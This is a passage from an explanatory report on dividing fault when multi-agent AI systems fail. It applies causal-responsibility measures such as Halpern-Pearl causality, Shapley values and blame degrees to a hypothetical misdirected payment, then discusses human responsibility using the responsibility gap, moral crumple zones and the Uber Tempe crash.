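All the accuracy figures so far depend on the label being correct. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions whether there is a single correct label. The researchers collected 289 logs and hired three experts after screening them with interviews and trial tasks. Each expert independently marked every step that helped cause the failure, gave a reason and described what the agent should have done.

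The experts disagreed about which step failed in up to about 60 percent of cases, sometimes because they had different ideas of how to do the task. Two analysts can read the same log correctly and still fault different steps. One who thinks the agent should have searched the web first may fault it for starting with code, while another who considers code a reasonable start may fault a later step.

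The 60 percent figure probably overstates how much experts would disagree under a strict definition, because the researchers deliberately gave them no guiding perspective and let them mark as many steps as they liked. Chen and colleagues asked for one component and one step, and their annotators agreed more often. Before discussing the doubtful cases, the annotators scored 0.72 for components and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is decent agreement, but competent people still initially chose different steps on many runs.

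In and colleagues (2026) also argue that benchmarks understate language models' ability by marking reasonable answers as wrong. When they sampled several answers from a model and compared them with the experts' various labels, the two sets matched closely. This is a fair criticism of single labels, though a model allowed several answers also has more chances to be right. Single labels also can't fully explain the low scores, since Chen and colleagues kept them and still raised accuracy considerably by restoring missing information.

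### When there is no single step

Attribution can fail because the record has gaps, because the decisive step is hard to find in a complete record, or because no step was decisive. TraceElephant roughly measures the effects of the first two. Gaps lower the accuracy of identifying the failing step from 30 percent to as little as 17 percent, and much of the 70 percent error rate on complete records comes from the difficulty of reading them. Benchmarks that require one label per run provide very little evidence about the third problem, because they don't allow "none" as an answer.

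The misdirected payment becomes such a case if we suppose that the payee changed banks without telling anyone. C then had no better account number to give, so its reply contains no error to correct. The remaining faults are D's missing score and A's lost instruction. Both mattered, but neither is decisive, because correcting either one alone would not have stopped the payment. An analyst could still identify the orchestrator's request to pay as the failing step, but the request was reasonable given the prompt at the time.

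The opposite problem arises when any of several corrections would have worked. If the scoring service and the orchestrator use different scales, as in the earlier example, changing either scale would fix the mismatch. Under the definition, the scoring service's step is the failing one because it came first. That rule suits a benchmark, which needs one answer, but it is a poor reason to charge the scoring service for the loss.

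### Using the result in a dispute

These labels would be weak evidence in a dispute between companies. The program from Deng and colleagues, the most accurate in the table, identifies the wrong component in 28 percent of runs. That error rate is tolerable in debugging, the purpose of Chen and colleagues' benchmark, because an engineer who checks the wrong step first loses only some time. A supplier blamed by mistake could lose €38,000.

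The companies would also dispute which definition to use. If compaction came after the name check, D would prefer the definition from Zhang and colleagues, under which the failing step is C's, and C would prefer the one from Chen and colleagues, under which it is D's. Each company could hire an expert who correctly applied a published definition and reached the answer that favored it. A more accurate program would not settle this, because the experts could agree on every event in the log and still reach different answers.

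The logs would also need checking, because a supplier facing a claim may have a financial reason to alter or withhold records. The researchers who collected the runs used in the benchmarks had no such reason.

A program can still help the company decide where to look. Deng and colleagues' program comes within three steps of the labelled error in 71.7 percent of Who&When runs. Jin and colleagues' top five candidates include the labelled step in 78 percent of the Captain-Agent runs in TraceElephant. Guo and colleagues estimate that analysing all 1,228 of their runs cost only about $1.90. In and colleagues' approach produces a shortlist with a reason for each candidate. This would be more useful to the manager than a single name, because an engineer could check each reason and a supplier could contest it.

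Suppose the manager's company runs such a program on A's complete log after the payee has supplied its current account number. The program could compare the two numbers and flag C's reply. It might also detect that the hold instruction disappeared during compaction. It could not determine whether the scoring service had failed to produce a score or the connector had dropped it, because both failures would look the same in A's log. The company would have to ask D or the scoring service for its records.

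## How can fault be divided when several steps contributed?

Even if A, C and D hand over their records and everyone agrees on what happened, the company still has to decide how much of the €38,000 to claim from each. Philosophers, computer scientists and game theorists have proposed several ways to measure how much each fault contributed, and these give different results for the misdirected payment.

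Let R be the stale entry in C's registry, D the score that the connector dropped, and I the hold instruction that A's orchestrator lost. (The company behind the connector is "supplier D" below, to keep it apart from the fault.) The payment goes astray if

R and (D or I)

and all three occurred.

### Which faults were causes?

The but-for test checks whether the harm would have happened without a given fault. As noted earlier, it identifies only R. It misses D and I because repairing just one of them would not have stopped the payment, although repairing both would have.

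The but-for test, which courts use widely, has a well-known weakness when two causes are each enough to produce the harm. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the example of a forest fire. An arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes, and either alone would have burned the forest down. Under the but-for test, neither caused the fire, because the forest would have burned down anyway.

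In *Causes and Explanations*, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl introduced a remedy that applies the but-for test under altered circumstances. If the instruction had survived, the payment would have gone astray without the score but been stopped with it, so D is a cause. If the score had arrived instead, I would be a cause by the same reasoning. R passes the but-for test under the actual circumstances. All three faults therefore count as causes, as they did under the NESS condition.

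The altered circumstances need limits, or almost anything could count as a cause. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If Suzy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Billy's throw, but nobody thinks he broke it. The definition excludes his throw because his rock never hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed, his throw makes no difference to whether the bottle breaks.

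*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) tightened the limits further by letting us hold other facts at their actual values but not change them. We can no longer suppose that the instruction survived, so neither D nor I alone is a cause. The two together are a cause, and each is "part of a cause". This version distinguishes cases where both faults were needed from cases where either was enough, though being called part of a cause rather than a cause makes little difference to supplier D.

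### From causes to numbers

*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, defines a fault's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that fault. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

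In the misdirected payment, R has a degree of 1 because nothing else has to change. D has a degree of 1/2 because one other thing has to change (the instruction must survive), and I has 1/2 for the mirror-image reason. These degrees add up to 2, so they are not shares of the loss. The reciprocal of each degree is the number of repairs needed to prevent the harm if that fault is among the ones repaired, which is one for R and two for D or I. That number is useful to an engineer, and Chockler and Halpern suggest the measure as a gauge of how well a system tolerates faults.

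Halpern admits that the formula is naive and mentions alternatives, such as 1/2ᴺ, which gives the same figures here. The formula does have some psychological support. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups counted triangles. The formula predicted how people assigned responsibility within a group better than either a plain but-for model or a model based on how far off each person's count was. This is evidence only of how people assign responsibility, and their judgments can be wrong.

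The Shapley value can divide fault into shares. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), its original purpose was to divide a surplus fairly among the producers who created it together. To divide a loss, the calculation starts with no faults, adds them one at a time, and assigns the whole loss to the fault that completes it. Each fault's share is the average of what it is assigned across every possible order.

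| Order of adding the faults | Fault that completes the loss |
|---|---|
| R, D, I | D |
| R, I, D | I |
| D, R, I | R |
| D, I, R | R |
| I, R, D | R |
| I, D, R | R |

R completes the loss in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3, and D and I get 1/6 each. C would pay €25,333, and supplier D and A would pay €6,333 each. The general formula, which *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies to groups of agents, is

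share of i = (1/n!) × Σ [v(faults before i, plus i) − v(faults before i)]

where n is the number of faults, the sum runs over all n! orders, and v is 1 if a set of faults sends the payment astray and 0 if it doesn't. Ten faults have over 3.6 million orders. Working with combinations instead of orders reduces the labour, but somebody would still have to know whether the payment goes astray under each of 1,024 combinations.

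### Why the answers differ

| Measure | R (C) | D (supplier D) | I (A) | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Cause | No | No | Finding a single repair that would have been enough |
| Halpern–Pearl, original version | Cause | Cause | Cause | Deciding whose conduct to examine |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Seeing how close each fault came to being decisive |
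| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | Dividing a fixed sum completely |
| Decisive-error rule | Everything | Nothing | Nothing | Choosing where to start debugging |

The decisive-error rule gives the same result as the but-for test because it also corrects one step at a time. The Shapley value assigns more fault to C than to the others because the harm required the wrong account number but only required either one of the other two faults. A and supplier D would argue for the but-for test, and C would prefer the Shapley value.

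The Shapley value is the best-supported method for dividing money. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) point out in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* that it is the only method that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the whole, renaming the parties changes nothing, and a party that contributes at least as much to every group in one case as in another gets at least as large a share in the first case. These conditions are hard to object to, but they apply only after somebody has listed the contributors and worked out what each combination would have led to, and most of a real dispute would be about those two steps.

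### What counts as a separate fault?

The shares depend heavily on how we count the contributing steps. We might count the dropped score and the lost instruction as one fault, a name check that did not work. Or we might count two avoidable mistakes by C, if the entry went stale only because C both misfiled the payee's letter and skipped its yearly review. We might also add the finance manager's approval, without which the agent would have paid nobody. The table gives the Shapley shares in each case.

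| How we count | C | Supplier D | A | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three faults | 67% | 17% | 17% | – |
| One failed check instead of D and I | 50% | 50% together with A | 50% together with supplier D | – |
| Two mistakes by C, both needed | 83% | 8% | 8% | – |
| Three faults and the manager's approval | 42% | 8% | 8% | 42% |

C's bill ranges from about €16,000 to about €32,000, although the events are the same in every row. The last row is absurd if approving the agent was reasonable, but the formula allows it. Anyone who leaves the manager off the list has already decided that her approval was not a fault.

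Experts can also change the result by describing the mechanism differently. Halpern shows that if we add a variable to the forest fire example for whether the match burned the forest without any lightning, the lightning becomes the only cause. Supplier D's expert could similarly add the event "the orchestrator looked for a score and found none". That event never happened, because the instruction was gone. If we hold that fact fixed, I becomes a cause by itself and D is not even part of one. A's expert could add "a low score arrived and the orchestrator ignored it", which never happened either, and get the opposite result. Both descriptions are accurate. Halpern regards this dependence on the model as an advantage because it makes people argue openly about which model is better, but it may not help a company trying to recover its €38,000.

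### What counts as normal?

People don't usually list oxygen as a cause of a forest fire. Halpern accounts for this by ranking situations by how normal they are and considering only alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened.

Suppose everyone in the trade knows that registries are usually a little out of date, and that this is why name checks exist. A correct entry would then have been unusual, so R becomes a background condition, like oxygen in a fire, and only D and I are causes. Now suppose instead that C has promised daily updates, while summaries routinely lose instructions. To show that D mattered, we have to imagine the score arriving and the instruction surviving, but it is now abnormal for the instruction to survive. So D no longer counts as a cause. Neither does I, because its test uses the same imagined situation, and only C is left at fault.

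Halpern concedes that this gives whoever builds the model a great deal of freedom. He suggests statistics, moral rules and conventions as checks on it, and notes that the law has its own standards of normal conduct in statutes, contracts and the idea of a reasonable person. These legal standards are much closer to what the suppliers would argue about. A dropped score makes the same causal contribution whatever the terms of supplier D's contract, but it is a breach if D promised to pass on every score, and perhaps not if D promised only to pass on scores "where available".

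Definitions of causation also disagree about whether a person causes a harm that they could have prevented only by luck. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes a case in which Bob is in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a secret 100-digit code. He runs away and the bomb explodes. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, running away is a cause, because entering the right code would have prevented the explosion. Under one version of the paper's own definition, the answer depends on which code Bob would have entered, so running away is not a cause if he didn't know the right one. That seems the better answer. Similarly, the finance manager could have prevented the loss by typing in the payee's current account number, but she had no way of knowing that it was needed.

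Chockler and Halpern use a separate measure, the degree of blame, to account for what an actor knew. It is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the actor considered possible, or should have, weighted by their probabilities. C's blame for leaving an entry out of date equals the probability it should have given to nobody catching the error later. If C should have known that many customers check nothing, its blame is close to 1. Supplier D's blame for dropping scores can't exceed the probability it should have given to the account already being wrong, which may be small. The measure leaves out intentions and alternative actions, both of which Chockler and Halpern say moral judgement needs.

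### Who could have prevented it cheaply?

None of these calculations considers what prevention would have cost. Friedenberg and Halpern include cost, starting from a case where individual blame seems to vanish. A hundred fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to do so, and all hundred overfish. No one of them could have saved the fish, but together they easily could have, unless it was very hard for them to coordinate. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore define the blame of a group as

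reduction in the probability of harm × (N − extra cost) / N

where the reduction is what the group could have achieved together, and N (here unrelated to the N above) sets how much cost matters. They take the best option available to the group, then use the Shapley value to divide the blame of the whole group among its members.

Suppose, using invented costs for the misdirected payment, that keeping the registry current would have cost C half of N, and that A and supplier D could have made their repairs for a tenth of N each. C could have prevented the loss alone, so its blame as a group of one is 0.5. Neither A nor supplier D could have prevented it alone, but together they could have, so their group blame is 0.8. The group of all three also scores 0.8, because its cheapest way to prevent the loss is still the repairs by A and supplier D. The Shapley value then gives C 42 percent of the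 blame and the other two 29 percent each, compared with 67 and 17 percent when cost was ignored.

This is an improvement because it captures the complaint that A ignored a cheap remedy, which the but-for test misses. In Friedenberg and Halpern's example, a committee fails to pass a bill that everyone wanted. A member who could have changed her vote at a cost of 500 gets a blame of 0.120, and one who faced a cost of 2,000 gets 0.073. But someone has to supply the costs, the beliefs and N, and a low cost does not create a duty. E could perhaps have compared names and account numbers itself for very little money, but whether it should have done so depends on what it had agreed to do.

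### Blame among agents that act repeatedly

Friedenberg and Halpern allow each party only one action. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare five methods of dividing blame among agents that make many decisions together. They measure how much better a group would have done if some of its members had acted as well as possible.

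The Banzhaf index resembles the Shapley value but gives every combination the same weight, and its shares of blame can add up to more than 100%. In the misdirected payment, it gives C 3/4 and the others 1/4 each, so the suppliers would owe €47,500 for a loss of €38,000.

The Shapley value avoids this, but it can give an agent more blame for acting better. In one simulation, an agent moves across a grid while a second agent can override its moves for a small penalty. The second agent performs best when it has an accurate picture of its partner's mistakes, but its Shapley blame is not lowest then. This is because the Shapley value also considers how the pair would have done if the partner had been faultless, in which case the overrides would be a waste. A company that added an expensive check because it distrusted C's registry could likewise get more blame for doing so.

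Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can avoid punishing improvement while also distributing the whole loss, treating equal contributors equally and sparing those who made no difference. Their own method, average participation, does not distribute the whole loss, but it comes closer to never punishing improvement. Applied to the misdirected payment, it assigns 33 percent to C, 19 percent each to supplier D and A, and the remaining 29 percent, or €10,857, to nobody. That may be fine for evaluating software agents, but somebody has to bear the unassigned loss. The experiments are small simulations, with two agents on a grid and four on a graph.

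They also examine what happens when the agents' conduct is only partly known. Using a best guess typically gives some agent too much blame. A cautious version never gives an agent more blame than it would get if all the facts were known, but leaves more of the loss unassigned as the uncertainty grows. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) takes the other approach in this section. It uses a search program to find the actual causes in a sequence of decisions, then calculates Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility for each.

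### Computing shares from provenance

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want agent systems to record enough for a program to calculate responsibility. By provenance they mean evidence of what each component contributed and what the party behind it could have known. They define a party's causal contribution as

κ = Pr(harm, given the run) − Pr(harm, given the run without the party's relevant decisions)

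A party's share is proportional to κ if a reasonably informed actor in its position should have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. A company therefore cannot escape fault by keeping itself ignorant. Any remaining fault goes to an institutional layer, meaning bodies that could have closed the gap through standards, certification, monitoring or compensation.

Foreseeability adds something to the but-for test, but κ is that same test with probabilities, so Supplier D and A each score zero for the misdirected payment, however foreseeable their faults were. Hu and colleagues' rule that no foreseeable contributor may escape responsibility covers only parties whose κ is above zero. Supplier D would get a share if we let the run vary, since the instruction may survive compaction in some reruns. But the definition holds other conditions fixed "where meaningful", so the two sides could argue about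 whether it is meaningful to hold the summary fixed. C's share must be above zero, but the institutional share is whatever remains, so the formula doesn't determine whether C bears 30 percent of the responsibility or all of it.

Hu and colleagues work through an example using WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on websites. A monitor trained on earlier runs sorts partial runs into states and estimates the risk that each state will soon lead to failure. One warning state is a badly aimed search query, which typically occurs a quarter of the way through a run and has a risk of 0.510. Hu and colleagues attribute it to the developer of the search skill, who did not specify what the skill should retrieve. Another is a detour to an outside search engine, with a risk of 0.434. They attribute this to the platform operator, who did not restrict navigation. The agent's developer also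 bears some responsibility for not testing the combination, and the user bears almost none.

The example contains no percentages. A party's share is a weighted sum over dimensions such as standards, regulation and professional practice, and Hu and colleagues leave the weights to be decided for each deployment. They argue, fairly, that explicit weights at least make disagreements visible. A bigger problem is that the monitor predicts failure but doesn't test what causes it. In the riskiest state, at 0.857, the agent returns to the home page early in the run. It could be doing so because it is already lost, and the example doesn't attribute this to anyone. A bad search query could likewise be the model's mistake rather than the skill developer's. The monitors predicted failure much better than chance on four benchmarks, so they may be useful for stopping a run in time, but this is weak support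 for holding anyone liable.

### When only the group can be named

In the version of the case where the payee changed banks without telling anyone, D and I are the only faults. Neither is a cause under the but-for test, but Halpern's 2015 definition treats the two together as the cause. The degree of responsibility and the Shapley value are both 1/2 for each fault.

Those halves follow from the two faults being interchangeable in the formula, so they aren't a finding. With more contributors, the numbers become too small to mean much. Each of the hundred fishermen has a degree of responsibility of 1/91, because ninety others would have had to hold back before his catch mattered. An equal division gives him 1/100.

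Some philosophers think that dividing fault among contributors can be wrong in principle. Friedenberg and Halpern cite Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew. The flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, and nobody can say how much of it is due to the carrots. On this view, a group can be responsible without its members' shares adding up to the whole, which contradicts one of the conditions behind the Shapley value.

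The comparison fits best where no step was a fault by itself. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can emerge from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach. If twenty agents from different companies each respond sensibly to the others and together drain a shared account, there may be no individual faults to enter into any of these formulas. An investigator could trace every message and payment and still be able to identify only the twenty agents as a group.

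## Is the authorising person to blame for a failure they could not see?

Under the Shapley value, the finance manager bears 42 percent of the fault for the misdirected payment, but only if her approval was a fault. Whether it was depends on how much control and knowledge a person needs before others can fairly blame her. Philosophers debated this question in connection with governments and computers long before AI agents existed.

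### Control and knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share. The person must have a causal connection to the outcome, usually with some control over it. She must be able to know and consider the possible consequences of her actions. She must also be free to choose. Nobody forced the manager to approve the agent, so only control and knowledge are in dispute.

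The authorising person chose to use the agent, set its limit at €50,000 and could have switched it off. She had no control over C's registry, supplier D's connector or the summary that omitted the hold instruction, and she didn't know anything was wrong with them. She therefore seems to meet the conditions for being responsible for the approval but not for the payment.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that we must be as precise about what people are responsible for as about who is responsible. We may find nobody who caused all the environmental harm from an oil spill, but we may well find who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, the manager let an agent pay suppliers without finding out what it does when a check returns nothing. She had control over that, and it describes what she did better than "€38,000 went to the wrong account" does.

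### Many hands

The phrase "many hands" comes from Thompson's earlier article about government, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision, people usually hold either the person at the top or the whole group responsible. Thompson thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He prefers to ask whether each person helped cause the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

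By this test, the manager isn't to blame merely because she signed the mandate. But in his 2017 chapter, Thompson rejects the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if everyone involved could use it, nobody would be responsible. He accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who didn't foresee a subordinate's particular mistake is still responsible if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

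Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in 1996. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, explain that she feared nobody would answer for harm done through computers, whether out of genuine puzzlement or to avoid blame. Besides many hands, she identified three barriers to accountability: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. She compared blaming a computer to blaming a bullet, which helps cause the harm but has no intentions.

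Supplier A could use the excuse about bugs and say that language models simply forget things, which sounds more plausible than the same excuse did in 1996. Cooper and colleagues accept that some errors are part of how machine learning works, but add that better tools can turn an "inevitable" error into a sloppy one. A's error is probably now a sloppy one, because Wang and colleagues have a low-overhead method of keeping instructions through compaction.

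Cooper and colleagues think that tracing harm through many contributors is a solvable technical problem. The misdirected payment can be traced if A, C and D all open their records.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, makes the more radical claim that for some machines there is nobody to blame. Normally, a manufacturer hands over control of a machine along with the operating manual, and responsibility goes with it. If someone burns down their house with a candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Machines that learn during use don't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its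 own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be fairly blamed for what they do. Society is unlikely to give them up, so it faces a responsibility gap.

The misdirected payment is a poor example of this gap because C's outdated entry and D's broken connector are ordinary data and software faults, which could occur without a machine learning anything. The lost instruction is a closer match, because a model wrote the summary and nobody could have predicted exactly what it would leave out. Still, anyone familiar with compaction could have expected it to omit something important sometimes.

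Matthias argues that statistical knowledge of this kind doesn't help to assign responsibility, because knowing that 97 percent of elevators run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors. He seems to dismiss it too quickly. If a manager knows that a system sometimes fails and uses it where failure is expensive, we can blame her for taking the risk even though she couldn't have known which payment would go wrong. Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without advertising their dangers, but he treats this as a separate point. For an authoriser it is the main point, because she approves a risk rather than a particular payment.

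### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, over a third of the core melted, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and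 the pilots failed to recover from a stall. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced them on that aircraft. Elish accepts that the operators in both cases made serious mistakes, but she objects that designers, managers and regulators had shared control of the situation and largely escaped the blame.

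Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Blame went to the manufacturer. The technician's screen had shown that no dose was delivered, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months looking for the cause. The finance manager is in much the same position as the technician, since "Invoice paid" gave her no sign of trouble. On Elish's account, outsiders would therefore be less likely to blame her.

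Her own company might blame her sooner. It can find out who authorised the agent in minutes, but may need months to find out what failed, and until then hers is the only name it has. Asking her to approve each payment would make her more likely to be blamed, because the company would have a record of her clicking "approve" just before the money left. Solozobov points out that such records cannot show whether a person's intervention was a real check or a formality.

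Elish's examples are famous accidents, so they don't show how common this pattern is. Awad, Levine and colleagues tested it more directly in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). They described imaginary crashes in which two drivers, human or machine, shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. If only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. If both a human and a machine made errors, participants blamed the machine less. This supports Elish's idea, but only for humans who did something wrong themselves.

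*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, the study of bail decisions mentioned earlier, found by contrast that participants blamed an AI and a human about equally for the same task, although they assigned more obligations to the human. In both studies, the researchers told participants what each party had done. The finance manager's colleagues would not know that, so the experiments are a weak guide to how they would treat her.

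### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to monitor the system and take over in an emergency.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. Smart Cities Dive reports that it recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, according to Fortune (2019), and Uber later said that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking and, five months before the crash, had cut the number of test drivers in each car from two to one. An interior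 camera showed Vasquez looking down towards her phone for an extended period.

In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its drivers ineffectively and failing to guard against complacency.

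In March 2019, eight months before the board adopted its report, an Arizona county attorney announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors did charge the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez deserved some of the blame, although this looks like a moral crumple zone because the only person convicted was the one nearest to the crash. Elish, writing before the charges, noted how quickly attention turned to the driver. Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but that charges against the driver were possible. However, Vasquez had more control than the term suggests. Watching the road was her job, she could have done it, and the board still considered her inattention the probable cause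 after a long investigation.

Blaming only the driver is harder to justify. People who supervise automation tend to lose concentration, and Uber had put one person alone in a car with its automatic braking disabled. By Thompson's standard, Uber's managers needed to foresee only that some driver would eventually look at a phone, not that this driver would do so that evening. The county attorney's decision doesn't contradict this, because a company can be morally at fault without having committed a crime that a prosecutor can prove.

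The finance manager has a much better excuse than Vasquez for what happened during the run. Vasquez could have seen Herzberg by looking up, but no amount of attention to the message "Invoice paid, €38,000" would have shown the manager that something was wrong. To blame the manager, we would have to find something she did wrong before the run.

### Blame for an earlier choice

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough for meaningful human control, because that person may lack the information or the options to affect what matters. They set two necessary conditions for such control instead. They mainly have weapons in mind, but they intend their account to cover other systems too.

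The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it. For example, a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies failed this condition because it was really detecting snow in the background. It gave correct answers until somebody showed it a husky in the snow. The payment agent similarly paid the right account as long as C's registry happened to be current. When the payee changed banks, the agent's choice of account did not change. The company's reason for holding low-scoring payments also stopped affecting the agent once compaction had removed the instruction to hold them. So the agent failed the tracking condition, perhaps for some time before the company lost any money.

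The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but we blame them for choosing to drink when they knew they would drive.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to several people, using the example of a pilot whose aircraft has a collision-avoidance system. The pilot has a duty to check beforehand, or have someone else check, whether the system will let him do what he ought to. If he neglects this and the system later leaves him unable to avoid a collision, we can trace his responsibility back to the missed check. But he also has to trust engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them let him down, that person may be responsible. Designers also have a duty not to make the pilot's check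 impossible.

The finance manager could likewise have asked beforehand what the agent would do if no score arrived. If suppliers had built the system so that she could not find out, part of the blame would move to them.

The comparison with drunk driving is limited, though, because everyone knows that alcohol impairs driving, while few finance managers know that an agent may lose its own instructions when it summarises. Tracing therefore still depends on what she knew, or should have known, when she approved the agent.

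### When ignorance is a fault

What people should know changes as a technology becomes familiar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, and found that it spread much faster than he had expected. Worms were new at the time, so it is debatable whether he was negligent. Today hardly anyone would accept his surprise as an excuse. Compaction is somewhere in between, because research on how it loses instructions has been published, but mostly people who build agents read it.

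Thompson says we should expect competent officials to anticipate the kinds of fault common in organisations like theirs. A finance manager should know that bank details go out of date, since that is one reason to compare account numbers with names. She should also know that a check can fail to return a result, and that someone has to decide what happens then. But it would be unreasonable to expect her to know about compaction. Supplier A has no such excuse, because it sells orchestrators, and the company's own engineers have little excuse.

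### Three finance managers

Suppose the manager asked A and supplier D for their records and a list of the services behind the agent, and both refused. She did what the pilot is supposed to do, and much of the blame for her ignorance belongs to the suppliers. But she also learned from the refusals that she would be unable to investigate a failure. She could have looked for other suppliers, lowered the limit to €5,000 or had someone phone payees before large transfers. If she did none of this and approved payments of up to €50,000, she knowingly took a risk. She would still deserve some credit for asking, since otherwise managers would have a reason never to ask.

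A manager is open to blame for never asking about the name check, but not for C's outdated entry. She could have discovered the check's weakness by asking A or running a test, and then insisted on a rule in fixed code. How much blame she deserves depends on her job. If the company had an IT department that approved new software and told her this agent was ready, she was entitled to rely on it, much as a pilot relies on mechanics. She deserves more blame if she bought the agent herself after watching a sales demonstration, because she had no such approval to rely on.

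A manager has the weakest excuse if A had warned her that long runs could lose instructions and she changed nothing. She knew how a payment might go wrong, even if she didn't know which one would. It matters that the warning was specific, because she could not have acted on "AI can make mistakes". She could still defend using the agent with a lower limit or an extra check if it made fewer mistakes than people who type in payments by hand.

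She might say she had no choice because her director had ordered her to go ahead. Thompson advises against taking such statements literally. Officials who make them usually mean that they didn't choose the options available to them, and we should ask what those options were. Even if she couldn't have stopped the project, she could probably have objected in writing or asked for a limit. A's warning doesn't clear A either, because A could have fixed the weakness but chose to announce it instead.

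### Owing an answer without deserving blame

All three managers owe the payee an explanation, including the one who did everything she could. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain itself to a "forum", the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face sanctions. They note that people can be accountable in this sense without being directly responsible for the harm, because of their position, their ability to explain or their money.

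In the misdirected payment, those three qualities belong to different parties. The manager has the position, her company has the money, and A, C and supplier D have most of the explanation. She can reasonably be expected to tell the payee what she knows, suspend the agent and ask the suppliers for their records, without having to say that the loss was her fault.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, assigns responsibility more firmly to the user's side. Burgess uses promise theory, which models systems as independent parts that can make promises only about their own behaviour. The recipient of a service is free to refuse it, and so is responsible for relying on it. For agents, this means that the orchestrating software must reject bad replies from models and tools, and that the agent's owner is ultimately responsible.

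Burgess's principle helps identify who could have refused. A's orchestrator, for example, could have rejected a reply with no score. But the freedom to refuse is of little use to someone who cannot tell that anything is wrong, and the principle doesn't distinguish between a recipient who ignored a warning and one who never got any. It supports making the company put things right better than it supports blaming the manager, who doesn't own the agent. Burgess also warns against the temptation to look for a human scapegoat in systems this complex.

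### The company as a body

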